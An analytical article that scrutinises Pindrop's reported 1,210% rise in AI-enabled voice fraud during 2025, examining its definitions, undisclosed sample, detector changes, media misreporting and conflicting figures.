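# Pindrop's report of a 1,210% rise in AI-enabled voice fraud in 2025

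## What Pindrop reported, and the terms needed to read it

On 4 February 2026 Pindrop, an American company that sells software for verifying callers and detecting phone fraud, reported that AI fraud against its customers had risen by 1,210% during 2025, or about thirteenfold. Traditional fraud, in which a human caller speaks in an unaltered voice, had risen by 195%, or almost threefold. Both figures come from Pindrop's web report *The Year Trust Broke: Inside the 2025 AI Fraud Spike* (2026). The company uses "AI fraud", or "non-live fraud", to mean fraud in which the voice is synthetic (generated by software), replayed from a recording, or modulated (a live speaker's voice altered by software).

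Pindrop wrote the report for executives who buy security software, and it ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. The evidence for the 1,210% rise is a footnote that reads "Pindrop analysis of AI fraud data from January-December 2025". The report does not give the number of fraudulent calls at the start or end of the year.

### The company

Vijay Balasubramaniyan, Paul Judge and Mustaque Ahamad founded Pindrop in 2011, and Balasubramaniyan is still chief executive. The Atlanta-based company traces its origins to PhDs from Georgia Tech and holds more than 300 patents in audio, biometrics, deepfake detection and authentication. It lists Andreessen Horowitz, IVP and CapitalG among its venture investors. In a September 2026 press release, which IT Business Net reprinted as *Deepfakes Are Hitting the Enterprise, but 90% Lack Purpose-Built Defenses* (2026), Pindrop said it served most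 of the biggest banks (14 of the top 20) and insurers (five of the top seven), along with three very large healthcare providers.

Pindrop sells its customers three main products, described on its *Our products* page. Passport checks whether a caller is the customer they claim to be. Protect scores each call for fraud risk. According to Biometric Update's *Pindrop now available on FICO Marketplace, makes Time's influencer list*, Protect starts working as soon as the call connects and combines the voice with data about the device, the caller's behavior and what other Pindrop customers have seen. Pulse estimates whether the voice comes from a live human.

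This gives Pindrop access to a very large number of real calls to banks, which most fraud researchers lack. It also gives the company a commercial interest in what those calls show. The data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the counts.

### How a customer call works

Most of the frauds in Pindrop's data happen in the contact center, the department that handles a company's customer calls. Someone who phones a bank first reaches the IVR (interactive voice response), the automated menu that asks callers to press a key or say what they want. Some IVRs also read out the account balance to anyone who enters a valid Social Security number, so a caller can get useful information before speaking to an employee.

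If the menu cannot resolve the request, the call passes to a human agent, who must verify that the caller owns the account. The agent may ask for personal facts such as a date of birth or a recent transaction, a method called knowledge-based authentication (KBA). The bank may also send a one-time password (OTP), a short-lived code, to the phone or email address on file and ask the caller to read it back. In its *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025), Pindrop cites an estimate by the research firm ContactBabel that 88% of caller interactions still depend on manual methods like these.

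One case in that earlier report shows when the checks happen during a call and how a patient caller gets through them. A man phoned a credit union in the Midwest, posed as a member, and tried to authorize a $1,900 payment through Zelle, a US service for sending money between bank accounts. He answered the KBA questions correctly. The credit union then texted an OTP to the member's registered phone, not the phone he was calling from, and he read the code back after hesitating for 28 seconds. When a second team asked for another code, he asked how long it would stay valid, said he needed the bathroom, came back 80 seconds later and passed again. The credit union later learned that he had been texting the real member all along and had tricked them into handing over the codes.

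Pindrop mentions no synthetic voice in this case. KBA and OTP were already failing to stop human callers before AI played much of a part, which matters for the argument the company made in 2026.

An agent who believes a fraudulent caller can send a payment, but can also reset the online password or change the phone number on file so that future codes go to the fraudster. Either change leads to account takeover, which means control of another person's account. Account takeover attempts made up 39% of fraud calls in the data Pindrop published in 2025. Another 45% were phishing calls, made to collect or confirm information, often for use in a later attempt.

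A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered audio, image or video that passes for a real person. KBA and OTP don't detect deepfakes, because they test what a caller knows or can receive, not how the caller sounds. Voice authentication compares the caller's voice with a stored profile of the customer's, but a close enough clone may match. This has created a market for liveness detection, software that estimates whether a voice or face comes from a live human. Pindrop distinguishes between the "real human" and the "right human", and a company that wants to know who is calling must check for both. The man who phoned the credit union would have passed a liveness check if he spoke in his own voice.

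### The rest of the report, and its argument

Pindrop surrounded the 1,210% figure with claims about particular industries and settings:

- **Healthcare.** At one large US provider, which Pindrop does not name, bots (programs that place calls automatically) accounted for more than half of all fraud, and some of them got into health savings accounts.
- **Retail.** AI fraud against Pindrop's retail customers rose 330% in two months, as fraudsters automated requests for refunds too small to attract a review.
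- **Meetings.** An employee joins a last-minute video call, sees and hears the company's chief financial officer, and sends money on the orders of a deepfake.

The evidence for these varies a lot. The meeting is a scenario for which Pindrop gives no company, date or sum. The healthcare claim comes from a single customer, and its dates vary. The report's summary says the provider received over 15,000 bot calls "in the summer of 2025", while the chapter on healthcare says "since the summer of 2025", a period that could run to half a year or more. Pindrop's *AI Fraud Is Surging* (2026), an article from March, puts all the calls "in a single summer". The retail figure covers more than one company. Pindrop also reported that traditional fraud in retail fell by 69% in November while non-live fraud rose by 56%, which it takes as a sign that fraudsters are switching methods. Across its whole customer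 base, though, traditional fraud nearly tripled over the year, so the published numbers don't show a general move away from the old methods.

From this material Pindrop builds an argument for buying a certain kind of software. It runs in four steps:

1. AI fraud is growing much faster than other fraud. The support for this is the pair of figures, 1,210% against 195%.
2. People cannot recognize it. Pindrop cites academic research for the claim that humans catch AI only about half the time, and concludes that training and awareness are no longer enough by themselves.
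3. KBA and OTP no longer stop it. Criminals can get hold of stolen personal data so easily that the right answer to a security question proves little.
4. Companies therefore need deepfake detection, which Pindrop calls "the missing layer".

The following sections test each step separately because the steps rest on different kinds of evidence. Only the first depends on Pindrop's count of AI fraud, so a flaw in that count would not affect the second or third. The credit union case supports the third step even though it involved no AI.

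The fourth step follows from the other three only if detection software works well enough on real calls and no cheaper or more reliable check would do the same job. A security chief could therefore accept everything Pindrop says about the threat and still spend the money on something else. In the report's closing questions and answers, Pindrop recommends combining "deepfake defense, fraud detection, and multifactor authentication", which correspond in order to its products Pulse, Protect and Passport.

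### How the figure traveled

A day after publication, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Voice and Virtual Meeting Fraud Surges 1000%+* changed the meaning of the 1,210% figure by presenting it as a rise across both voice calls and virtual meetings. Pindrop discusses meetings but gives no count of fraudulent ones, and its March article describes the AI fraud data only in terms of synthetic, replayed or modulated voices.

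Pindrop claimed only that AI fraud was growing faster than traditional fraud, which a small category can do for years while remaining small. The trade news site CIO Dive wrote that AI fraud "has now outpaced traditional fraud", which could easily be misread to mean that AI fraud is now the larger of the two. A Pindrop spokesperson told CIO Dive that the analysis covered more than 50 major US customers. The site also reported an estimate of $1 billion in combined losses. Its sister site CFO Dive ran nearly the same text, so the two articles amount to one piece of reporting.

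KnowBe4's *AI-Driven Fraud Surged by 1200% in December 2025* (2026) makes a smaller error. Pindrop wrote that AI fraud surged 1,210% "by December 2025", but KnowBe4's title changes "by" to "in", which places a year's growth in a single month. The post quotes Pindrop's sentence correctly one paragraph further down. KnowBe4 sells security awareness training and ends the post by recommending it, while Pindrop used the same figure in a report that calls training insufficient.

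*AI and Payments Fraud*, an article from the Bank of New York Mellon, attributes the 1,210% figure to "a third report" and does not name Pindrop in the text. The footnote cites Infosecurity Magazine, so a reader would have to go to the magazine to learn that the figure came from a company that sells fraud detection. Biometric Update was more careful in *Zoom expands Pindrop deepfake detection to customer service*, which told readers that the report relied on internal data. It also included Pindrop's explanation for the rise, that synthetic voices had become fast enough for live conversation.

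None of this coverage contains a second count. The 1,210% figure is one company's measurement, and it doesn't become more reliable when several articles repeat it.

Pindrop has continued to use the figure in its marketing. A press release of 17 March 2026, in which Pindrop (2026) launched an AI tool for fraud investigators, cites it as a reason why older ways of establishing trust are under pressure. The article on AI fraud, published the next day, adds that attacks now have "higher success rates" but gives no data to support this. By September, in a release that IT Business Net reprinted, Pindrop put the growth of AI-driven attacks at 1,680% from the fourth quarter of 2024 through June 2026, eight times the growth of traditional attack types. That period is longer and has a stated starting quarter, which the February figure lacks, so the difference between 1,210% and 1,680% does not measure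 growth in the first half of 2026.

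## Establishing what was counted as AI fraud

Pindrop counts a fraudulent call as AI fraud if the voice is synthetic, replayed or modulated. Some calls that fit this definition involve no AI. The definition comes from Pindrop's March article, because the February 2026 report did not define the term.

Elsewhere in that article, Pindrop defines AI fraud more broadly, as the use of generative AI, deepfakes or automation to carry out scams at scale. That definition would include phishing emails, fake chat sessions and bots that file refund requests on a retailer's website. These have no voice to classify, so they fall outside the data Pindrop described. Deepfake video meetings do have a voice, but without a published count of them, the safest reading is that the 1,210% figure measures phone calls.

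### Synthetic, replayed and modulated voices

Text-to-speech software produces a synthetic voice by reading out written text, either in a generic voice or in a clone of a particular person's. Computers have long been able to read text aloud in a robotic voice, but today's convincing voices depend on AI. A person may still be running the conversation when the voice is synthetic. In one case in Pindrop's *2025 Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025), a global retailer's contact center received tens of thousands of fraudulent refund requests a month. Callers took 10 to 20 seconds to answer a question. Pindrop thought they were people, not bots, and took the delay as a sign that they were using text-to-speech to hide their identity or get around a language barrier.

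Replay doesn't require AI, since a fraudster can play an ordinary recording of the real customer through a speaker into the phone. Pindrop acknowledged in 2025 that even a television or radio in the background can set off a replay detector. Replays outnumbered synthetic voices by about two to one among the non-live calls, fraudulent or not, that Pindrop detected in 2024, so most of those calls need not have involved AI. The February 2026 report does not include such a breakdown.

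Voice modulation alters the voice of a person who is talking live, so "non-live" is an odd name for it. Phone apps can raise or lower a voice's pitch with ordinary audio processing, but convincingly changing someone's accent and timbre during a call usually takes AI. Pindrop names Respeecher, a company whose voice-conversion tools are used in dubbing and gaming, as a maker of software that can do this.

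Modulation may also be a recent addition to the count. In 2025 Pindrop described non-live calls as those with signs of a synthetic or replayed voice, and left modulation out. Synthetic and replayed voices together made up 0.90% of confirmed fraud in 2024. In a separate sample of 4,215 confirmed fraud calls to nine financial institutions, Pindrop found voice manipulation, a term that also covers modulation, in 952 calls (23%). If those institutions were typical, modulation was far more common than synthetic speech and replay combined, and adding it partway through a series would multiply the total.

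Pindrop's later figures suggest that it does not count all voice modulation as AI fraud. Barr (2026), a vice president at Pindrop, put AI-backed activity at about 8.7% of contact center fraud in the first quarter of 2026, up from less than 1% a year earlier, in *Five Hidden Costs of Bots in Your Healthcare Contact Center*. If Pindrop counted every modulated call, a starting share below 1% would be inconsistent with the nine institutions, where a fifth of fraud calls used modulation. Either those institutions were unusual or Pindrop counts only some modulated calls. Splitting the 1,210% figure by type of voice would show how much modulation contributes to it.

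### The sample and the missing data

All that Pindrop has disclosed about its sample is what its spokesperson told CIO Dive, that it covered more than 50 major US customers. How the company chose them is unknown. Pindrop had disclosed more the year before, when it gave 79 customers as the basis for its general fraud rates and 130 million calls as the basis for its deepfake rates. For the 1,210% figure, it has not published:

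- the number of AI fraud calls at the start and at the end
- the total number of calls it monitored, without which nobody can work out a rate
- the two periods it compared
- how it or its customers confirmed that a call was fraudulent
- whether the same customers were in the data all year

The phrase "by December 2025" suggests a comparison with January 2025, but Pindrop could also have compared the last quarter with the first, or December 2025 with December 2024. If the baseline is January alone, unusually little fraud that month would inflate the reported rise.

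Pindrop has been careless with a starting rate before. In its 2025 report, it wrote that deepfake attacks had risen by more than 1,300%, from one every two days to seven a day, a fourteenfold rise that matches the percentage. In the press release announcing the report, Pindrop (2025) gave the same percentage but a starting rate of one a month, which would make the rise about 21,000%. In February 2026, Pindrop cited the 2025 report for a different figure, an 880% rise in deepfake attacks in 2024.

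The missing information about confirmation matters even more because a voice that software flags as non-live may belong to an honest caller. Some people with disabilities speak through a cloned voice. Pindrop notes in the February report that medical providers may use AI agents to verify a patient's insurance and patients may use AI to translate during a call. Barr says many organizations cannot reliably tell legitimate automated calls from hostile ones.

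Pindrop's figures for 2024 suggest that a count of flagged calls could be hundreds of times larger than a count of confirmed frauds. About one call in 106 was non-live. Fraud of every kind occurred in one call in 599, and synthetic or replayed voices made up 0.90% of that fraud, or one call in about 67,000. On these numbers, roughly one non-live call in 600 was a confirmed fraud. The estimate is rough because the rates come from different samples and some of the other non-live calls may have been frauds that nobody confirmed. If the 1,210% figure includes unconfirmed calls, growth in harmless uses of synthetic speech would push it up.

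Pindrop has since disclosed slightly more about a later figure, a 1,390% rise in AI attacks between the fourth quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026. In *Five AI-Powered Attacks Every Payer Needs to Know*, Grimm (2026), a healthcare strategist at Pindrop, says the figure is based on a study of more than 700 million customer calls. He also reports a 6,400% rise "at the customer level", to an average of 287 attacks a day. His text compares that average with the year before, but his footnote compares it with the previous five quarters. He does not give the number of customers, the total number of attacks or the method of confirming fraud.

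### The healthcare bots

The healthcare case in the February report may not meet Pindrop's own definition of AI fraud. Pindrop put the exposure from the provider's 15,000 bot calls (the money in accounts that the callers reached or targeted) at over $40 million. But its researchers found no lag and none of the traces that text-to-speech software leaves in audio. They inferred that the callers were bots from "programming-style" commands, which suggested to them that a script was running the calls at near-human speed. They also detected background noise like a call center's.

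Pindrop does not explain what a programming-style command is, and several kinds of caller could produce this evidence. A simple program could dial the number and send keypad tones, with no voice and no AI. A program could also play recorded words, which would count as replay. The voice could be synthetic but too good for the detector to catch. Or people could be working through a script in a busy room, which would explain the background noise better than a program on a server. Without knowing which of these happened, a reader cannot tell whether the calls involved AI at all or were AI fraud in Pindrop's sense.

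In its March article, Pindrop mentions bot attack patterns separately from the AI fraud data, so it may have left the 15,000 bot calls out of the 1,210% figure, though it does not say so outright. At the end of 2024 Pindrop was reporting about seven deepfake attacks a day, or roughly 210 a month if that was a total for all its customers. The bot calls, spread from June to December 2025, would come to more than 2,100 a month from a single provider. Including them could produce most of a thirteenfold rise with little change anywhere else.

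A later Pindrop case study, *How Optum Used Real-Time Bot Detection*, probably concerns the same provider. Optum is part of the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group. Pindrop does not link the two accounts, but both involve health savings accounts and bots in the phone menu, and their dates overlap. Much of the evidence is again the callers' behavior. They moved through menus with "mechanical precision" and without the hesitation of real members. Pindrop also credits its product Pulse with flagging synthetic and bot-generated voices within seconds. If this is the same provider, that is hard to reconcile with the earlier failure to find text-to-speech artifacts, unless the bots or the detector had changed.

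If Optum is the provider, its figures fit better with the 15,000 calls having come from the summer of 2025 onward than during that summer alone. Pindrop's *AI Attacks in Healthcare* (2026), published six days after the March article, also dates the calls from the summer onward. Monthly bot calls at Optum climbed to a peak of 6,668 in January 2026 and fell to 383 in April. Pindrop puts the total for the twelve months to April at more than 30,000. If 15,000 calls had come in the three summer months and the volume had kept climbing until January, the total would have passed 40,000.

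Pindrop's *How Real-Time Bot Detection Shut Down 94.3% of IVR Attacks* (2026) is an earlier version of the Optum case study that doesn't name the company. It puts the organization's call volume at more than 10 million a year, so bots placed only roughly 0.3% of calls even there.

### How the count could rise without more fraud

The provider in the February report learned how much of its fraud came from bots after it installed Pindrop's software. When a company starts looking for a kind of fraud, its count can go from zero to thousands even if criminals do nothing differently. Pindrop's raw count across all its customers would rise in the same way if more companies joined during 2025, or if existing customers ran the detector on more of their calls.

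There is some sign that coverage did grow. Pindrop's deepfake rates for 2024 are based on 130 million calls, or about 33 million a quarter. Grimm cites 700 million calls for the following period, which overlaps with the last quarter of 2024. That is about 117 million a quarter, or three and a half times as many. Pindrop may have assembled the two sets of calls differently, so this is weak evidence. A rate per million calls, for customers that Pindrop monitored all year, would remove the effect of growing coverage.

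Improvements to the detector could also raise the count. Developers train a detector on speech from known speech engines, the programs that generate synthetic voices, and it is more likely to miss speech from other engines. Pindrop trained its detector on 10 engines in 2022, 120 in 2023 and 500 in 2024. With each addition, the detector can identify AI fraud that it would previously have classified as fraud by a live speaker. The expansion to 500 came before 2025, so it would inflate the year's growth only if customers received the improved detector after the starting month. Any engines that Pindrop added during the year could have the same effect. However, if fraudsters adopted new engines faster than Pindrop could train on them, the true rise was larger than the published one.

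Pindrop could settle this by running its December detector over recordings of the January calls. It already promotes "look-back" technology that rescores old calls in light of new cases. A trial at a large national bank uncovered up to 22% more fraud this way. Any customers who began using the technology late in 2025 could have raised the count for the later months, but a 22% increase is small compared with a thirteenfold rise.

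The number of confirmed frauds also depends on how many suspicious calls investigators review. For example, one customer quoted by CIO Influence said Fraud Assist, Pindrop's tool for investigators, was helping its team handle significantly more fraud cases without more staff. Pindrop launched the tool in March 2026, too late to affect the 2025 data. But if companies gave AI-flagged calls more attention as 2025 went on, they would have confirmed more AI fraud from the same number of attacks, which would again bias the figure upward. Monthly totals of calls flagged, reviewed and confirmed would show whether that happened.

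A seasonal peak would inflate the figure if Pindrop compared a quiet January with a December full of holiday orders and refund requests. Comparing the same month in both years would remove most of that effect. The November retail data don't look purely seasonal, though, because a busy season should raise every kind of fraud, and live fraud fell. Fraudsters may have switched methods, as Pindrop believes. But the same pattern would appear if Pindrop's detector had become better at recognizing synthetic voices and so classified more calls as non-live instead of live. That alone could explain both the 69% fall in live fraud and the 56% rise in non-live fraud if non-live fraud had been about 1.2 times as common as live fraud in October. Pindrop gives no counts that would rule this out.

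Traditional fraud grew to 2.95 times its starting level, which provides a partial check on the AI figure because new customers, higher call volumes and a busy season would tend to inflate both. This growth is surprising, since Pindrop had forecast that the fraudulent share of calls would grow by 8% in 2025, after growing 26% in 2024. It had forecast 162% growth in deepfake fraud. Its forecast for 2024 had also been too low, so the missed forecast is weak evidence of a change in what Pindrop measured, but such a change may account for part of the near tripling.

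If the whole rise in traditional fraud came from such changes, and they affected AI fraud equally, AI fraud would still have risen to 4.4 times its starting level (13.1 divided by 2.95). This calculation cannot correct for changes that affect only the AI fraud count, such as a better detector, wider use of Pulse or the addition of modulated voices. To rule those out, Pindrop would have to publish monthly counts for each type of voice, from a fixed group of customers, using one version of the detector for the whole year.

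## Working out how large the rise is

AI fraud among Pindrop's customers rose 1,210% during 2025, so there were 13.1 times as many cases at the end of the year as at the start. Traditional fraud rose 195%, to 2.95 times its starting level. These multiples don't show how common AI fraud became, because a rise from 10 cases to 131 and a rise from 1,000 to 13,100 are both rises of 1,210%.

To work out how large the rise is, a reader needs to know what share of fraud was AI fraud at the start. Pindrop's February 2026 report does not give that share, and neither does the coverage of a survey the company published in September. Pogorelec (2026), in *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one*, reported that nearly three-quarters of the security leaders Pindrop surveyed had encountered or suspected a deepfake attack in the past year. That is a share of respondents, so a company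 with one suspicious call counts as much as a company with thousands. The best substitute for the missing figure is Pindrop's 2024 data, published in June 2025.

### The share of fraud that used AI

In its 2025 report, Pindrop put machine-generated voices, meaning synthetic or replayed ones, at 0.90% of confirmed fraud in 2024. Their share rose from below 0.3% in each of the first two quarters to 0.70% in the third and 1.95% in the fourth. The quarterly figures cover only the part of each call that a human agent handled, so they are not strictly comparable with the annual figure.

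The starting share for 2025 could be either the annual figure, 0.90%, or the fourth-quarter figure, 1.95%. The fourth-quarter figure is closer in time. But the annual figure covers whole calls, and it agrees better with Barr, the Pindrop vice president, who put AI-backed activity at under 1% of contact center fraud in early 2025.

The table below uses both growth rates, and each row starts from 10,000 frauds of all kinds. In the first row, 90 of these are AI frauds, and multiplying by 13.1 gives 1,179. The other 9,910 are traditional frauds, and multiplying by 2.95 gives 29,235. AI fraud then makes up 1,179 of 30,414 cases, or 3.9%. The last row gives the starting share at which AI fraud would have equalled traditional fraud by the end of the year.

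| AI share at the start | AI frauds, start to end | Traditional frauds, start to end | AI share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90% | 90 to 1,179 | 9,910 to 29,235 | 3.9% |
| 1.95% | 195 to 2,555 | 9,805 to 28,925 | 8.1% |
| 18.4% | 1,838 to 24,078 | 8,162 to 24,078 | 50% |

These rows are only illustrations because they combine a starting share from one Pindrop report with growth rates from another. The two reports may cover different customers and kinds of voice.

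Still, they show that AI fraud can grow much faster than traditional fraud yet add far fewer cases. In the first row, traditional fraud added about 18 new cases for every new case of AI fraud. In the second row, it added about eight. A fraud team that looked only at the growth rates would miss where most of its extra work came from. Pindrop encouraged that mistake in its March article, which took the two growth rates as a sign that fraud was moving from "primarily manual and human to machine-driven". The wording in CIO Dive could suggest that AI fraud outpaced traditional fraud in volume as well as in growth. For that to be true, AI fraud would have needed a starting share of more than 18%, about nine times the higher of the two estimates.

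One of Pindrop's own findings does pass that threshold. At the nine financial institutions it studied separately, 23% of confirmed fraud calls showed some form of voice manipulation, including live modulation. If Pindrop had counted all such calls as AI fraud, and those institutions were typical, AI fraud would have made up about 56% of the total by the end of 2025. Barr's figure of 8.7% for the first quarter of 2026 makes this very unlikely for Pindrop's customers as a whole.

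The 8.7% figure is closer to the second row of the table. Pindrop has reported that AI attacks rose 1,390% between the fourth quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, to 14.9 times their earlier level. If AI fraud started at 1.95% of the total, and assuming traditional fraud tripled over the same period, its share would have reached about 9%. That matches the 8.7% figure well, although Barr's starting share of under 1% is inconsistent with 1.95% only one quarter earlier. A working estimate for the end of 2025 could be 4% to 8%, with the upper part of that range somewhat more likely.

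If both kinds of fraud kept growing as they did in 2025, AI fraud would overtake traditional fraud between about August 2027 and early 2028. Pindrop's later numbers suggest slower growth. Its 1,680% rise through June 2026 is also measured from the fourth quarter of 2024, and means an increase to 17.8 times the starting level. If this figure belongs to the same series as the 1,390% rise, and each describes the last quarter of its period, AI attacks grew by about 19% in the whole second quarter of 2026. The thirteenfold rise reported for 2025 averages 24% a month.

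### Non-live calls and confirmed fraud

An estimated one in 600 non-live calls was a confirmed fraud in 2024, about the same as the rate for all calls, which was one in 599. Machine-generated voices were thus about as common among frauds (0.90%) as among all calls (0.94%). On these figures, knowing that a caller's voice was machine-generated would have done almost nothing to help a bank judge whether the call was fraudulent. The comparison is rough, since the general fraud rate comes from 79 customers and the non-live rate from a sample of 130 million calls.

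The two shares also rose together. Non-live calls made up 0.12% of all calls in the first quarter of 2024, 0.28% in the second, 0.92% in the third and 2.11% in the fourth. Machine-generated voices made up 0.70% of fraud handled by agents in the third quarter and 1.95% in the fourth.

Fraudsters and honest callers may have taken up synthetic speech at the same pace. But the same pattern would appear if Pindrop's software often reacted to something unrelated to fraud, such as a television in the background, which is as likely to be on during a fraudulent call as during an honest one. About two-thirds of the non-live calls were replays, so harmless recordings could account for a good part of the total.

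A bot that only checks balances in the phone menu never speaks to an agent, so the bank may never find out that the call was fraudulent. If many non-live frauds went unconfirmed for this reason, the link between machine-generated voices and fraud was stronger than the published rates suggest.

The 1,210% rise in AI fraud could simply reflect a general rise in non-live calls in 2025. Checking this would require the share of all calls that were non-live at the end of 2025. Pindrop left that share out of its February report, although it had published it for every quarter of 2024.

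### What Pindrop had forecast for 2025

The reported rise of 1,210% is far above the 162% growth in deepfake fraud that Pindrop forecast for 2025 in June of that year, mostly because the two figures measure different things. The forecast was about AI's share of fraud over a whole year, which Pindrop expected to rise from 0.8% in 2024 to 2.1% in 2025. (Elsewhere in the forecast report, it gave 0.90% instead of 0.8%.) The 1,210% figure appears to compare the number of cases at the start of 2025 with the number at the end.

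The forecast also required little further growth. AI's share of the fraud that agents handled had already reached 1.95% in the last quarter of 2024, so the share only had to stay near that level for the forecast to come true. Similarly, Pindrop expected non-live calls to grow by 155%, to 2.3% of all calls, when they had already reached 2.11%.

The outcome can be compared with the forecast by assuming that both kinds of fraud grew at a steady monthly rate during 2025. AI fraud over the whole year would then be about 4.7 times what the starting pace would have produced, and traditional fraud about 1.8 times. If AI fraud started at 0.90% of the total, it would make up 2.3% of the year's total, close to the 2.1% that Pindrop predicted. If it started at 1.95%, it would make up 4.9%. So AI fraud could have risen thirteenfold between January and December even if Pindrop's forecast of its share was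 nearly right.

Pindrop's forecast for fraud in general was further off. The company expected the fraudulent share of calls to grow 8%, from one in 629 to one in 584. Elsewhere in the same report it gave the 2024 rate as one in 599, which would make the expected growth less than 3%. It already had data from January and February 2025 when it made this forecast. Yet traditional fraud nearly tripled, and since almost all fraud was traditional, total fraud must have roughly tripled too.

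If Pindrop monitored the same number of calls throughout 2025, fraud rose from about one call in 600 to one in 200. That is much faster than the rise in the company's earlier data, where the rate took three years to double, from one in 1,199 calls in 2021 to one in 599 in 2024.

The alternative is that Pindrop monitored many more calls. If the fraud rate had risen only to the forecast one in 584, the number of calls would have had to almost triple for fraud to triple. Growth in existing customers' call volumes is unlikely to explain that, because volumes among Pindrop's cloud customers grew by just 15.5% between 2022 and 2024. But Pindrop could have gained new customers, or existing ones could have sent more of their calls through its software. The number of calls behind Pindrop's AI figures grew about three and a half times, which is weak evidence of this kind of expansion. A change in how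 customers confirmed fraud could have had a similar effect.

Wider coverage seems the most likely explanation for most of the tripling, though Pindrop has published nothing to confirm it. If so, the chance that any given call was an AI fraud rose by a factor of about 4.4, not 13, which is still a very fast rise for one year. The lower figure is more useful to a bank that wants to know how its own risk changed, because a bank does not receive more fraudulent calls when Pindrop signs up another customer.

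### Estimating the number of frauds per day

Pindrop's 2024 data allow a rough estimate of how many AI frauds the 1,210% figure represents. The deepfake analysis covered 130 million calls. At one fraud in 599 calls, these would include about 217,000 frauds. An AI share of 0.90% gives about 1,950 AI frauds in the year, or a little over five a day. The same calculation for the last quarter, when the AI share was 1.95%, gives 11 to 12 a day.

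A chart in the 2025 report provides a check on the estimate for the last quarter of 2024. It shows machine-generated voice attacks per day in that quarter for four groups of customers: 5.5 at large national banks, 3.1 at regional banks, 1.7 at other banks and financial institutions, and 0.5 at insurers. These add up to 10.8 a day, close to the estimate. Pindrop does not make clear whether the chart shows totals for each group or averages per institution, but the match suggests totals.

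If the starting rate was five to 11 AI frauds a day, multiplying it by 13.1 gives roughly 70 to 140 a day at the end of 2025. On the same basis, traditional fraud would have risen from about 590 cases a day to 1,700. These totals are for a group of companies that includes some of the largest banks in the United States. If growth was steady, there would have been between 9,000 and 19,000 AI frauds over the whole year. Wider coverage during 2025 would not change these totals, but the later ones would then come from a larger number of calls.

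Pindrop's own figures for daily attacks vary too much to confirm the estimate. Its 2025 report gives a rate of seven deepfake attacks a day, which falls within the range of five to 11 and would become about 92 a day after a thirteenfold rise. The earlier rate is less certain, because the report puts it at one attack every two days and the press release from Pindrop (2025) puts it at one a month.

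The lower starting rate may come from a July 2024 remark by Pindrop's chief executive, Vijay Balasubramaniyan. He said that customers had seen about one attack a month during 2023, and an average of one per customer per day in the first four months of 2024. Biometric Update's *Pindrop raises 100M in venture debt to scale voice deepfake protection* (2024) described this as an increase of 450%. Going from one a month to one a day would be a thirtyfold increase, or about 2,900%, or more if the monthly figure was a total for all customers.

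Balasubramaniyan used the daily figure again in April 2025, when he told the Biometric Update podcast that Pindrop was seeing "a deepfake a day per customer" and that some customers were seeing seven. Taken literally, his two statements show no growth in the average between early 2024 and early 2025, though Pindrop reported a rise of more than 1,300% over that period. It is also unclear from them whether "seven per day" is a total for all customers or the rate at the worst-hit ones. If 50 customers each averaged one a day, there would have been at least 50 attacks a day at the start of 2025, and a 1,210% rise would have brought that to about 650 by the end.

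It is also unclear whether the 287 attacks a day that Grimm, the Pindrop healthcare strategist, reported for early 2026 were a total or an average per customer. He said this was a 6,400% rise, which implies a starting rate of 4.4 a day. If both numbers were totals, the starting rate would fit the low end of the estimate, but the growth would be more than four times the 1,390% he gave for AI attacks overall. If 287 was the average per customer, 50 customers would have received over 14,000 attacks a day, so "attack" would have to mean something much more common than a confirmed fraud.

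### Conflicting figures for 2024

Pindrop has published three different percentages for the growth of deepfake activity or attacks in 2024: 1,300% in its report, 680% year over year on a web page summarizing that report (Pindrop, 2025), and 880% in a figure it cited in February 2026.

The 680% can be reconstructed from the share of all calls that were non-live, which averaged 0.12% in the first quarter of 2024 and 0.94% over the whole year, a rise of 683%. Pindrop could call this year-over-year because it considered the first quarter similar to 2023. The 680% therefore covers all non-live calls, most of which were not confirmed as fraud, whereas the 1,300% refers to attacks. The report also describes the 680% rise as an increase "by 6.8x", but a 680% rise makes something 7.8 times as large.

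Comparing the first quarter with the last in the same series gives a much larger number. Non-live calls went from 0.12% to 2.11%, a rise of about 1,660%. Citi's summary of an interview it published with Rahul Sood, Pindrop's chief product officer, gives these end points with the wrong multiple. It lists the rise in machine-generated calls as 6.5 times, from less than 0.1% to over 2%, but that would be at least a twentyfold rise.

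The 880% figure is harder to explain, because no pair of quarters in Pindrop's published series for non-live calls or AI fraud shows the 9.8-fold increase it implies. Combined daily attacks at banks and insurers rose by even less, about 440%, from about two in the first quarter of 2024 to 10.8 in the last.

The data for a single year support growth figures from 440% to 1,660%, depending on whether Pindrop counts calls or frauds and which periods it compares. All of these are steep rises, and all could be correct. But without knowing which measure and periods Pindrop used for the 1,210% figure, nobody can tell whether AI fraud grew faster in 2025 than in 2024. The two figures easiest to compare in Pindrop's publicity, 1,300% and 1,210%, would suggest that growth slowed slightly.

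### The retail figures

Among Pindrop's retail customers, AI fraud rose by 330% in two months, to 4.3 times its starting level. On average, it slightly more than doubled each month. At that pace it would grow more than 6,000-fold in a year, so the figure can only describe a short burst.

Pindrop does not name the two months. It called November 2025 "a massive turning point" for retail, but non-live fraud rose by only 56% that month. If November was one of the two, AI fraud must have grown by about 176% in the other, either October or December (4.3 divided by 1.56 is 2.76).

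Live retail fraud fell by 69% from October to November, so the ratio of non-live to live fraud became five times as high. The change in total retail fraud depends on how much of it was non-live in October. If 2% was, the total fell by about two-thirds in November and the non-live share rose to 9%. The total would have grown only if more than 55% of the October cases were non-live.

A large fall in retail fraud during the holiday season would be odd in a year when, according to Pindrop, traditional fraud nearly tripled. It would also contradict the company's forecast that retail fraud would more than double in 2025, from one call in 127 to one in 56.

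A single fraud ring could have produced these numbers. Pindrop's 2025 report describes mass refund requests at a global retailer from callers who used nearly identical scripts and often had similar accents, which Pindrop took as a possible sign of one overseas operation. If a group of that size switched from its own voices to text-to-speech, live fraud would fall and non-live fraud would rise in the same month. If it also made fewer calls, or if some of its synthetic voices escaped detection, total recorded fraud would fall too. Pindrop does not say how many retailers are behind the November figures, so readers cannot tell whether they describe the industry or one or two large customers.

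The 2025 press release is also inconsistent about retail. Its subheading lists a 107% rise for retail under "synthetic voice attacks", but the report and a later passage in the release give 107% as the growth in all retail fraud, from 0.38% of calls in 2023 to 0.79% in 2024.

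## Checking the figure against other counts of AI fraud

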